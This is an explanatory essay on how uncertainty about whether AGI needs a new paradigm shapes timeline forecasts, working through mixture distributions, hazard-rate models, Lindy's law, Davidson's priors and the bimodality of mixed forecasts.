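# How the probability that AI needs a new paradigm shapes forecasts of when AGI will arrive

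## What does it mean to split an AGI forecast into two branches?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories plan around guesses about when such systems will arrive, and those guesses differ by decades.

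Much of that distance comes from disagreement over whether today's methods will reach AGI with more computing power, more data and some incremental improvement, or whether somebody has to discover something fundamentally new first. Sarma and colleagues consider this arguably the central disagreement in the field. People who think today's methods are enough point to scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as computing power and data grow. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and the optimists see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular scale. Doubters answer that current systems lack capacities such as causal reasoning or an internal model of how the world behaves. They add that good public text is finite and that developers will probably use it up between 2026 and 2032.

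A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs a new paradigm has two forecasts, an early one for the case where today's methods are enough and a much later one for the case where they are not. The overall forecast combines the two, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each case.

### A probability for every date

A timeline distribution gives a probability for each possible arrival date of a stated AI milestone, including "never" if the forecaster allows it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode, or peak, is in 2028, but Kokotajlo puts only 27% on arrival by that point because so much of the probability lies in a long tail of later years. His median, the date by which he gives the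 milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, is 2030. His 80% interval runs from 2027, when that chance is 10% (the 10th percentile), to sometime after 2050, when it reaches 90% (the 90th percentile). Ord's own distribution, which is broader and for a different milestone, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

A single curve contains all of these numbers. Let F(t) be the cumulative probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. The curve starts near zero and never falls, and the median is the date at which it crosses 0.5. If the forecaster thinks the milestone might never arrive, the curve levels off below 1, and the gap between that level and 1 is the probability that it never arrives. A forecaster who puts more than 10% on "never" has no 90th percentile, because the curve never reaches 0.9.

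The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t. Its value at the start of 2100 is the post-2100 mass, which includes the probability that the milestone never arrives. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the milestone arrives in the next short interval, given that it has not arrived yet. Both terms come from the study of mortality, where the hazard is a living person's risk of dying soon.

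### The mixture formula

Call the case in which today's methods, scaled up and incrementally improved, reach the milestone the current-methods branch, or C. The new-insight branch, N, is the case in which the milestone needs at least one idea that today's research programme does not contain. The weight w is the probability of N, which leaves 1 − w for C. The overall forecast is then the mixture

F(t) = (1 − w)F_C(t) + wF_N(t).

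Here F_C(t) is the probability of arrival by time t if current methods are enough, and F_N(t) is the same probability if they are not. Each is weighted by the probability of its case. The formula is exact whenever the two cases exclude each other and together cover every possibility. The survival function has the same form, S(t) = (1 − w)S_C(t) + wS_N(t).

The formula averages probabilities at a fixed date. It does not average dates, and the difference is large enough to need an example.

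### A running example

Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster estimates when AGI in the RAND sense will first exist, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it. She measures time in years from that month. For branch C she uses a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 years and a log standard deviation of 0.6. A waiting time is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve, so it can never be negative and has a long tail towards late dates. The log standard deviation sets the spread as a ratio. With a value of 0.6, about two thirds of the probability lies between the median divided by 1.8 and the median multiplied by 1.8. The 80% range for branch C is 2.3 to 10.8 years, or about 2029 to 2038.

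For branch N she puts a 10% chance on "never". If the milestone does arrive, she models the wait as lognormal with a median of 40 years and a log standard deviation of 0.7, which gives an 80% range of roughly 2043 to 2125. Including the 10% chance of "never", the branch reaches a 50% chance of arrival after 44 years, in 2071. Other shapes would be defensible, such as the mixture of Erlang distributions (waits for several steps in a row) suggested in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

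With w at 30%, the mixture looks like this:

| Arrival by January of | Branch C | Branch N | Mixture, w = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 2037 | 88% | 2% | 62% |
| 2047 | 99% | 14% | 74% |
| 2067 | over 99.9% | 45% | 83% |

The mixture reaches 50% after about 7 years, at the start of 2034. Averaging the two branch medians with weights of 70% and 30% would instead give nearly 17 years. The branches differ even more in their hazards than in their medians. If AGI has not arrived by January 2032, the chance that it arrives in the next twelve months is 24% in branch C and about 0.2% in branch N.

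### Where "new" begins

A weight of 30% means little until the forecaster says what would count as a new idea, and the word "paradigm" does little to clarify that. For example, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called reinforcement learning for reasoning a "new paradigm". In this kind of training, a model works through problems, earns reward for good answers, and so learns to write out long chains of thought. Amodei used the term because this training changed what developers were scaling, whereas many improvements only make the same kind of training cheaper, which he described as shifting the curve. Up to 2023, developers had mainly scaled models pretrained on internet text, and in 2024 a new stage of training became a focus as well.

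About a year and a half later, the same technique was ordinary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the current paradigm as pretraining on large bodies of human data, then several stages of fine-tuning that include reinforcement learning, then extra computation, retrieval and tools during use. The resulting model has frozen parameters, so it does not keep learning from its work. The report distinguishes two kinds of change beyond this paradigm. *Evolutions* are additions that a very large research community is already pursuing on frontier-scale models, including continual learning (learning on the job without forgetting), much longer working memory, and training for robust decisions in interactive settings. *Paradigm shifts* are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, and are much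 harder to predict.

Branch N, as defined above, covers the cases where AGI needs a paradigm shift. An idea counts as part of today's research programme, rather than a paradigm shift, if a large community is already working on it at frontier scale, even if nobody has made it work yet. A forecaster could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that bigger pretrained models alone would reach AGI, 25% that AGI also needs reasoning training but nothing more, 40% that it needs continual learning or some other evolution as well, and 30% that it needs a paradigm shift.

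| What counts as new | Her weight w |
|---|---|
| Anything beyond pretraining, so reasoning training is new | 95% |
| Anything beyond the current paradigm, so continual learning is new | 70% |
| Only a paradigm shift | 30% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current paradigm as it stands will not reach human-level AGI, and they think it will have to evolve in some ways. A reader who fully agreed would put w close to 100% in the middle row, but could still put it at 10% in the bottom one.

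Redrawing the line should not change the overall forecast, because it only moves possibilities from one branch to the other. In the running example, suppose the dates in branch C are the same whether or not AGI needs continual learning. With the bottom row's line, w is 30% and the chance of AGI by January 2037 is 62%. With the middle row's line, w rises to 70%, but branch N now also contains all the cases where continual learning was the only missing piece, and AGI arrives early in most of them. The chance of AGI by 2037 within branch N therefore rises from 2% to 51%, and the overall chance is still 62%. Someone who used the 70% but kept the old, slow branch N would get 28%, even though only the definition of a new paradigm had changed.

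This mistake would be easy to make, since people tend to quote a branch's probability without saying what counts as a new paradigm. Even careful definitions are unclear in places. Genewein and colleagues name explicit representations of world models as a possible paradigm shift, but a page later they treat robust internal world models as a research direction within the present paradigm. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, sees continual learning as a bigger change than the word "evolution" suggests. He puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

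Sarma and colleagues count fewer changes as part of the current approach than the DeepMind group does. Their "sufficiency" camp allows for incremental architectural improvements but not for targeted innovations such as new training paradigms. One of their examples of a targeted innovation is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, a design that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 to learn abstract representations of the world by observation. In one sense nobody has to discover this design, because it has already been described, but by the test of frontier-scale work it would still count as missing until a large community took it up.

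### Enough for what, and in what sense

The weight also depends on the milestone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguish several. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two members gave median forecasts of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the automated coder. A more demanding milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

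Expert-level AI in this broad sense includes expert-level coding, so it needs any idea that the coder needs. That means w can only stay the same or rise from the coder to the broader system. One person could consistently put w at 5% for the coder and 30% for the broader system if they think, for example, that software work gives plenty of clean feedback and most expert work does not. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that argued frontier AI already deserved the name AGI. By that definition, the milestone has passed and w is zero.

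Transformative AI does not fit on this ladder. The term originally meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and many systems short of AGI might conceivably do that. AGI might also exist for years before the economy looked very different. Sarma and colleagues point to the electrification of American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability. A late date for transformation is therefore weak evidence of a high w, because the forecaster may simply expect slow adoption.

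A method should count as "enough" only if it would reach the milestone with the computing power and data that developers could plausibly obtain, since a method that works in principle might still need a computer that nobody can afford to build. A shortage of money or chips, or a law that halts development, delays the milestone without creating a need for a new idea, so it belongs in the dates of branch C. The AI Futures Project sets such obstacles aside in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The running example makes a similar simplification, since its branch C leaves no room for a permanent halt.

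The case where AI systems built with today's methods discover the missing idea themselves is harder to classify. It belongs in branch N by definition, because the milestone still needed a new idea, although one could say that today's methods were enough indirectly. Some sceptics doubt that such systems could make the discovery. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of this position, in which current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. A forecaster who expects the discovery would move the dates in branch N earlier and leave w unchanged.

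### The charge of false dichotomy

One objection is that the split is artificial, because missing ideas vary in size and so do opinions about them. Sarma and colleagues themselves call the positions in the debate "idealized points along a spectrum", and note that a researcher may expect continued gains from scaling along with significant architectural changes between one scale-up and the next. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander uses history to make the same point. He lists landmarks on the way to modern language models, including neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer architecture in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He then asks which of these will turn out to be the most recent common ancestor of AGI and today's models. The missing idea is fairly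 shallow if AGI branches off after the transformer, and very deep if it branches off before deep learning.

The complaint is right about the world and does no damage to the formula. Let D stand for the depth of the deepest idea still missing, on whatever continuous scale one likes, and pick a line d. Either D is at most d or it is greater, so

F(t) = P(D ≤ d) × P(arrival by t, given D ≤ d) + P(D > d) × P(arrival by t, given D > d).

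This is the same mixture as before, with w = P(D > d). It works for any line d, even if ideas don't fall into two distinct kinds, just as we can count the people over 1.8 metres without assuming that people come in two heights. But two weights are comparable only if they use the same line. If one person says 30% and another says 70%, they may disagree deeply about AI, or they may be using different rows of the table above.

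Part of the objection still holds. Even a well-defined line between the branches is useful only if needing a new paradigm would delay AGI by a long time, as it does by assumption in the running example. Alexander doubts that it would in reality. He argues that even if AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, that advance could come within a few years.

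## When would a missing insight arrive?

In the running example, the median time to AGI is 40 years, counting only the cases in which the missing idea eventually comes. Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten puts the median at 9 or 16 years, and a forecasting method from 2021 can put it at more than three centuries. All of these figures come from short formulas, so it is fairly easy to see where the calculations differ.

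In branch N, the time until AGI is the wait for the insight plus the time needed to turn it into a working system. ChatGPT, for example, came five years after the transformer. Alexander expects a shorter lag next time because most of those five years were spent scaling up, and the big laboratories now own enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. That seems right if the new method runs well on the chips they already have. The formulas below mostly describe the wait for the insight alone, so a forecaster who expects a two-year lag can add two years to each date.

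### The same chance every year

The simplest model gives the insight a constant hazard rate h. The probability that it has not arrived after t years is then

S(t) = e^(−ht).

If the insight has a constant hazard rate of h per year, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a median of 0.69/h years and a 90th percentile of 2.3/h years. A hazard of 2% a year gives a median of 35 years and a 90th percentile of 115 years, with a 10% chance that the insight comes within about five years.

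An exponential wait is memoryless, so if twenty years pass without the insight, the median is still 35 years away. But nobody has measured the rate of such discoveries, as people have for radioactive decay. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should average over the possibilities. Her hazard will then fall over time, because each year without the insight is some evidence that the rate is low. For example, if she thinks 5% a year and 0.5% a year are equally likely, her hazard starts at 2.75% and falls to 1.1% after 40 years without the insight.

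### Several insights in a row

Perhaps AGI needs k new ideas, each of which makes sense only once researchers have the one before. The waits then add up. If every step has the same hazard h, the total follows a gamma distribution:

S(t) = e^(−ht) × [1 + ht + (ht)²/2! + … + (ht)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

The average wait is k/h. Splitting the same average wait into more steps makes an early arrival much less likely, because several lucky finds have to follow one another. With an average total wait of 40 years:

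| Steps | Chance within 10 years | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 28 years | 92 years |
| 2 | 9% | 34 years | 78 years |
| 4 | 2% | 37 years | 67 years |

The hazard now rises over time. With four steps, it is 0.6% a year after 10 years and 4.5% a year after 40, because researchers have probably completed most of the steps by then. A long period without AGI therefore lowers the hazard if the main uncertainty is how hard the problem is, but raises it if the work is known to be a sequence of steps that people are gradually completing.

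The weakness is that nobody knows k or whether the steps have to come in order. If researchers could look for all four ideas at once, the average wait would be 21 years instead of 40.

Researchers at the Median Group tried in 2018 to estimate this from history. They listed the major technical insights behind AI, going back as far as Han-dynasty China, and built an interactive model around the list. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights have already been found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. The post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes a later version, which assumes that progress in AI relies on accumulating insights that improve performance without using more resources, and that extra computing power will not be enough on its own.

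The forecast then depends almost entirely on the user's guess about what share of the necessary insights the field has already found. If insights keep coming at a steady pace and the field has found a share f of them in T years, the rest will take T(1 − f)/f years. Counting from 1956, that is about 70 years if researchers have half of the insights, 18 years if they have 80%, and 8 years if they have 90%. A list of past discoveries provides some evidence about the pace but none about how many insights are still missing.

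### Learning from the failures so far

Another approach starts from the fact that people have tried for decades to build AGI without succeeding. Davidson (2021) took this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

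He began with a rule that Laplace devised for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Assume that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of no success in the next m years is

(n + 1)/(n + 1 + m).

Davidson counted 64 years without AGI between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of AI as a field, and 2020. This gave a chance of AGI in the following 16 years of 1 − 65/81, or 20%.

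Davidson thought this was much too high. Applied in 1956, the rule gives the founders of the field a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability* based on classes of comparable projects, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and he favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Users of his framework also decide when serious research began, how quickly failures should lower the estimate, and what counts as one trial.

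The last of these choices matters a good deal. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and a calendar year as the trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 came to 4%. When Davidson counted researcher-years instead, his central estimate was 8%, and when he counted growth in the computing power used for AI, it was 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so the coming years contained disproportionately many trials. He blended these versions, put an initial weight of 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an overall chance of 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

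These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they use the record only up to 2020 and deliberately exclude what AI systems can do. A more durable finding is that the long record of failure is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. In Davidson's framework, anyone who put less than about 5% on AGI by 2036 had to be relying mostly on the belief that, in 1956, AGI was probably hundreds or thousands of years away. He also tried versions in which AGI required a sequence of achievements. These lowered the probability of AGI in the first decades after 1956 but hardly changed the figure for 2036, because they left open how many of the achievements were already complete.

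A forecaster could apply the framework to branch N. The version with calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, updated for 71 failures by January 2027, gives a 370/(370 + m) chance of no success in the next m years. The chance of success within ten years is then about 3%, and the median wait is 370 years.

### Lindy's law

Alexander's calculation uses the same formula with a different clock. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Applied to the gap between major advances, it becomes

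S(t) = a/(a + t),

where a is the number of years since the last comparable advance. One way to derive it is to suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. There is a 50% chance that we are in the second half, in which case the remaining wait is shorter than a. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, which leaves at most a/3 to go. And there is a 10% chance that we are still in the first tenth, with at least 9a ahead of us.

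Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning. He reports the medians and the 25th percentiles, and concludes that even somebody who thinks AGI needs another advance of that size should put 25% on getting it in the next three to five years. That is about as long as some people expect AGI to take with language models alone. He mentions that the distribution has a heavy tail but does not say how heavy. Counting from May 2026, when he published the essay:

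| | As big as the transformer (a = 9) | As big as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25th percentile | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| Median | 9 years | 16 years |
| 90th percentile | 81 years | 144 years |
| Chance of arrival after 2100 | 11% | 18% |

The mean wait is infinite because S(t) shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so very late dates keep adding to the average without limit. The same law therefore gives a new paradigm a real chance of arriving in the late 2020s and a real chance of not arriving this century. I think both predictions deserve about equally little trust.

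The result depends heavily on which past breakthrough the years are counted from. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning but not language models, which fits one of Alexander's two columns. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects a combination of deep learning with something else. If the missing idea were as deep as the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, a would be 59, the 25th percentile 20 years and the median 59. Alexander argues against going back that far because the human brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely be one too, and deep learning looks like a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on computer hardware. Still, the formula doesn't include earlier gaps between breakthroughs, and on his list 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning.

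The next big advance may also not be the one AGI needs. Lindy's law follows from assuming that big advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and giving that rate an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. If each such advance has only a probability q of being the one AGI needs, the formula becomes S(t) = a/(a + qt), and every percentile is 1/q times as far away. With q at 50%, the transformer column has a 25th percentile of 6 years and a median of 18.

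Alexander suspects that the law is too pessimistic. Ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, but fields also gain researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually leave the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems will add to that number, so he treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait. If he is right, the probability of a long wait is lower than the table shows.

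### Would the trend carry on regardless?

Alexander also argues that the wait for a new insight would hardly matter. In the past, he says, new paradigms allowed scaling to continue once old ones stopped turning scale into results efficiently. Language models still benefit from scale, so laboratories have little reason to risk much on alternatives. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, one of which will work. Progress would then resume at the old rate from where language models stopped. On this view, the best forecast is an extrapolation of the current trend, even for someone who is sure that language models will never become AGI.

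In the mixture, this means that F_N is nearly the same curve as F_C, so the weight w would hardly affect the forecast.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo also asked whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope of a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trend tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need. He did not build this idea into the forecast, but it is useful for examining Alexander's claim, because progress under a new paradigm need not continue at the old rate.

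Suppose AGI is D years of progress away at the present pace. The trend stalls after s years, the replacement takes another g years to find, and progress then resumes at r times the old pace. AGI arrives after

T = s + g + (D − s)/r

years. Let D be 10 and s be 4. Alexander's scenario has g at about half a year and r at 1, so AGI comes after 10.5 years. If the replacement takes 9 years to find, AGI comes after 19. If it is ready on the day of the stall and doubles the pace, AGI comes after 7, sooner than if language models had gone all the way. The formula leaves out one more possibility, which is that the new method starts well below the level of the old one and has to catch up.

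The doubtful part is the short gap between a stall and the new paradigm, which is hard to reconcile with the Lindy calculation in the same essay. Suppose language models stall three years from now. Counting from the transformer, the calculation gives a 28% chance that the new paradigm has arrived by six months after the stall. Counting from the start of deep learning, it gives 18%. Alexander could answer that the laboratories are not seriously looking yet and would find the idea much faster once they needed it. If so, the years since 2017 are weak evidence of how long a serious search would take, and the argument depends on the claim that a good enough proposal already exists.

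Recent history gives him some support. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), alignment researcher Abram Demski says that developers twice changed their methods as the old ones ran into limits, adding training on human feedback in 2022 and reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024. The second change persuaded Demski that the laboratories were not locked into one approach. However, both changes built on existing language models, so they would not count as paradigm shifts under the definition of branch N used here. They are better evidence that branch C covers a broad range of methods than that the insight required in branch N would arrive quickly.

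The AI Futures Project also applies Lindy's law to trends, using the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The group would not confidently extrapolate the METR trend for thirty years. If the language-model trend also dates from 2017, Lindy's law gives the same probability distribution for how long the trend will last and how long the next paradigm will take to arrive. If the two are independent, there is an even chance that the trend breaks before the next paradigm arrives.

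### The case for a long wait

Demski's opponent in that debate was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk and thinks most people who work on it expect AGI too soon. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the leading laboratories' current work would produce AGI by 2030, while Demski had put the chance of AGI by then at about 60%. Both meant something more powerful than AGI in the RAND sense, which makes a long wait easier to defend.

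Benson-Tilsen argues that a very capable mind probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and that there is no strong evidence that we have most of them. Evolution found them through an enormous search in which each variant got feedback on how a whole organism behaved over its life, while AI training mostly gives feedback on short, separate tasks. He doubts that models can learn the ideas from human writing, because people publish their results but leave out the false starts and discarded combinations that led to them. Most researchers never have such an idea, a lucky few have one, and only an epochal genius has several.

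He concludes that our beliefs about when AGI will come should be fairly uninformed, and that an uninformed forecast is spread out and has long timelines. But an uninformed forecast doesn't have to have long timelines. Lindy's law is about as uninformed as a forecast can be, and its median with the transformer clock is nine years. His timelines are long because he thinks that AGI probably needs several more ideas, that such ideas are very hard to find, and that the leading laboratories are not working on them.

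In an earlier forecast, Benson-Tilsen gave a probability of 3% to 10% for the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% for the 45 years after that, with a median of around 2075. He had little confidence in the exact numbers, but they imply that the hazard (the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened already) rises from about 0.5% a year to about 1.3%, as one would expect if several discoveries have to follow one another. Under Lindy's law, the hazard is instead 1/(a + t), which starts at 11% or 6% a year and only falls.

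Demski agrees that AGI needs more ideas but expects them to be easier to find. He says that in many fields, a competent person who isn't a genius can find several worthwhile improvements in a career. Ideas for making AI more capable are also quick to test, and a laboratory that fails can try again. He sees no good reason to exclude the past decade of AI progress when estimating how fast the rest will come. I find it hard to say who is right, since each extrapolates from a different history. Later progress could most easily weaken the part of Benson-Tilsen's case that relied on the poor performance of 2025 models on novel problems, but his point that deep ideas are rare does not depend on that performance.

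They also disagree about which inputs matter. Demski expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after 2030, because spending on computing cannot keep growing at its recent rate unless something quite extreme happens. Benson-Tilsen had argued before the debate that rapid growth in computing power makes AGI more likely only if the other necessary inputs are growing too, and that the supply of people doing deep original work on intelligence is growing much more slowly. In Davidson's framework, they disagree about what counts as a trial, the choice that moved his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%.

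### If the current wave fizzles

The comments on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) include a more direct estimate of branch N. Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues in the piece that a different and much more powerful kind of AI has yet to be discovered. One reader objected that people expect AGI soon only because language models have succeeded. The reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models turn out not to be enough, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

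Another reader replied by pointing to the falling price of computing. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 at the time, and might cost $30,000 five years later. If AGI becomes feasible once researchers can afford many experiments at that scale, the next decade is promising whatever happens to language models. This reader thought such reasons alone could justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI within a decade, and put the chance at around 20% if progress fizzles, depending on how. The first reader asked why the yardstick should be a human lifetime rather than evolution, which involved far more computation. The second gave some weight to both, and by the end they were not sure that they disagreed.

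A 20% chance over ten years corresponds to a median of 31 years with a constant hazard, or 40 years under Lindy's law. The running example also has a median of 40 years, if the idea ever comes, but it gives the first decade only 2%. The same comparison for the other models, starting in January 2027 and ignoring any lag after the insight:

| Model of branch N | Chance within 10 years | Median |
|---|---|---|
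| Lindy's law, a = 9 | 53% | 9 years |
| Lindy's law, a = 16 | 38% | 16 years |
| Constant hazard of 2% a year | 18% | 35 years |
| Davidson's rule, calendar years, first trial 1 in 300 | 3% | 370 years |
| Four steps averaging 10 years each | 2% | 37 years |
| Running example, including "never" | 2% | 44 years |

The constant hazard model and the four-step model have almost the same median, but the constant hazard model gives a nine times higher probability that the insight arrives in the next decade. Someone who says only that a new paradigm is "decades away" could hold either view.

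### When near-human AI joins the search

All of these models treat the wait in branch N as independent of how current methods develop, but it may not be. Systems that fall short of AGI could still write most of the code and run most of the experiments in the search for the missing idea. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo expects new paradigms to follow soon after automation greatly accelerates AI research. Benson-Tilsen accepts that automation would help but thinks it unlikely to speed up the relevant research more than about twofold, since giving researchers more spare time does not make deep ideas come faster. With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the median wait is 35 years. If AI multiplies that hazard from the fifth year onwards, the median falls to 20 years with a multiplier of 2 and to 8 with a multiplier of 10. The closer current methods come to AGI before they stall, the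 more they can help, so evidence of rapid progress should bring forward the dates in branch N as well as those in branch C. The mixture formula still holds, but a forecaster who revises F_C and leaves F_N unchanged has probably made a mistake.

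## Does a two-branch forecast have two peaks?

A forecast that combines an early case with a late one often has only one peak, even when the two cases are very different. Most published AGI forecasts have a single peak a few years away, followed by a long tail, but the forecasters may still be thinking in two branches.

A forecast's peaks are peaks in its density f(t), the slope of F(t), which gives the probability per year around each date. If the density is 2% a year, about 1% of the forecast's total probability falls in the next six months. The hazard rate is also a probability per year, but it assumes AGI has not arrived yet. Densities mix the same way as probabilities, so f(t) = (1 − w)f_C(t) + wf_N(t).

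### How far apart the curves must be

Statistics teachers often use adult height as an example of a distribution with two peaks, one for women and one for men. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) checked the example against a national survey of Americans in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of about 2.9 and 2.75 inches. An equal mix of two bell curves with these values has a single broad peak.

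When two bell curves have equal weights and the same standard deviation σ, their sum has two peaks only if the means are more than 2σ apart. The proof is short. A bell curve bends downwards, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upwards, like the side of a bowl, beyond that. By symmetry, the combined curve is level at the midpoint between the means. If the means are more than 2σ apart, the midpoint is more than σ from each of them, so both curves bend upwards there and the level point is the bottom of a dip. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards and the level point is the top of the only peak. With d for the distance between the means and m for the midpoint, the curvature is

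f″(m) = (f(m)/σ²) × [(d/2σ)² − 1],

which is positive only when d is greater than 2σ. At exactly 2σ, as Cook, in *Adult heights and mixture distributions*, points out, the top is completely flat.

Just beyond the threshold, the dip is shallow. Schilling and colleagues calculate that it is 36% deep only when the means are about 3σ apart.

With unequal weights or spreads, the separation needed for two peaks depends on both. Separation can be measured as the distance between the means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. With equal weights and spreads, this ratio has to exceed 1. If the spreads are equal but the weights are 70% and 30%, it has to exceed 1.36. If one curve is 0.6 times as wide as the other, the threshold is 0.96 when the narrow curve has 30% of the weight and 1.26 when it has 70%. The threshold is higher in the second case because a narrow curve is already tall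 for its weight and extra weight makes it taller, so its steep downward slope outweighs the gentle rise of the wider curve beside it.

Data can also show peaks that the underlying distribution doesn't have. Photographs of students lined up by height sometimes show two peaks, partly because people an inch or two short of six feet tend to round up. One photograph from 1914 shows two peaks even though all 175 students were men. A second peak in a chart of a few dozen AGI forecasts would therefore be weak evidence that the forecasters fall into two groups.

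### Densities in the running example

In the running example, branch C is narrow and branch N is very wide. The table gives the mixture's density for three weights. The last column gives probability per doubling of the wait instead of per year, which is the same as plotting the forecast against the logarithm of the wait.

| Years after January 2027 | w = 30%, per year | w = 50%, per year | w = 80%, per year | w = 50%, per doubling |
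|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 11.15% | 7.98% | 3.21% | 19% |
| 5 | 9.35% | 6.71% | 2.76% | 23% |
| 10 | 2.60% | 2.07% | 1.26% | 14% |
| 13 | 1.33% | 1.26% | 1.16% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.63% | 0.90% | 1.30% | 12% |
| 24 | 0.55% | 0.86% | 1.33% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.39% | 0.64% | 1.03% | 18% |
| 60 | 0.22% | 0.36% | 0.58% | 15% |

With a 50% weight on each branch, the density peaks in mid-2030 and falls at every later date. The branch medians are 35 years apart (5 years for C, and 40 for N if the idea ever comes), but the curve has no second peak. It has only a shoulder between about 15 and 25 years out, where the fall slows a lot.

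The late branch, N, is too spread out to form a peak of its own. Its 80% range covers about 82 years, while branch C's covers less than nine. Branch N's density therefore never exceeds about 1.6% a year, compared with a maximum of 16% for branch C. The means of the two branches are about 45 years apart, and their standard deviations also add up to about 45 years, which makes this a borderline case under the rule for bell curves. That rule doesn't strictly apply to these lopsided distributions, but it gives the right impression.

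At a weight of 80%, the forecast has a faint second peak. After 13 years the density has fallen to 1.16% per year, and it then rises to 1.33% around 2050. With these branches, a second peak appears only if the weight exceeds about 63%.

### Does a breakthrough have a date?

Whether the forecast has two peaks also depends on how the forecaster models the wait for the missing idea. If she replaces branch N with the earlier model of four steps averaging ten years each, then at a weight of 50% the density falls to 0.99% per year at about year 17 and rises to a small second peak of 1.13% at about year 30. A constant hazard or Lindy's law can't produce a second peak, because under both the density of branch N is highest at the start and falls from then on. Once branch C has passed its peak, both parts of the mixture are falling.

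One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* also argues, without mathematics, that the scenario with a major scientific breakthrough "doesn't create a bump", because the breakthrough could have happened yesterday. Another guesses that the timeline follows some kind of power law, which would also fall steadily, like Lindy's law.

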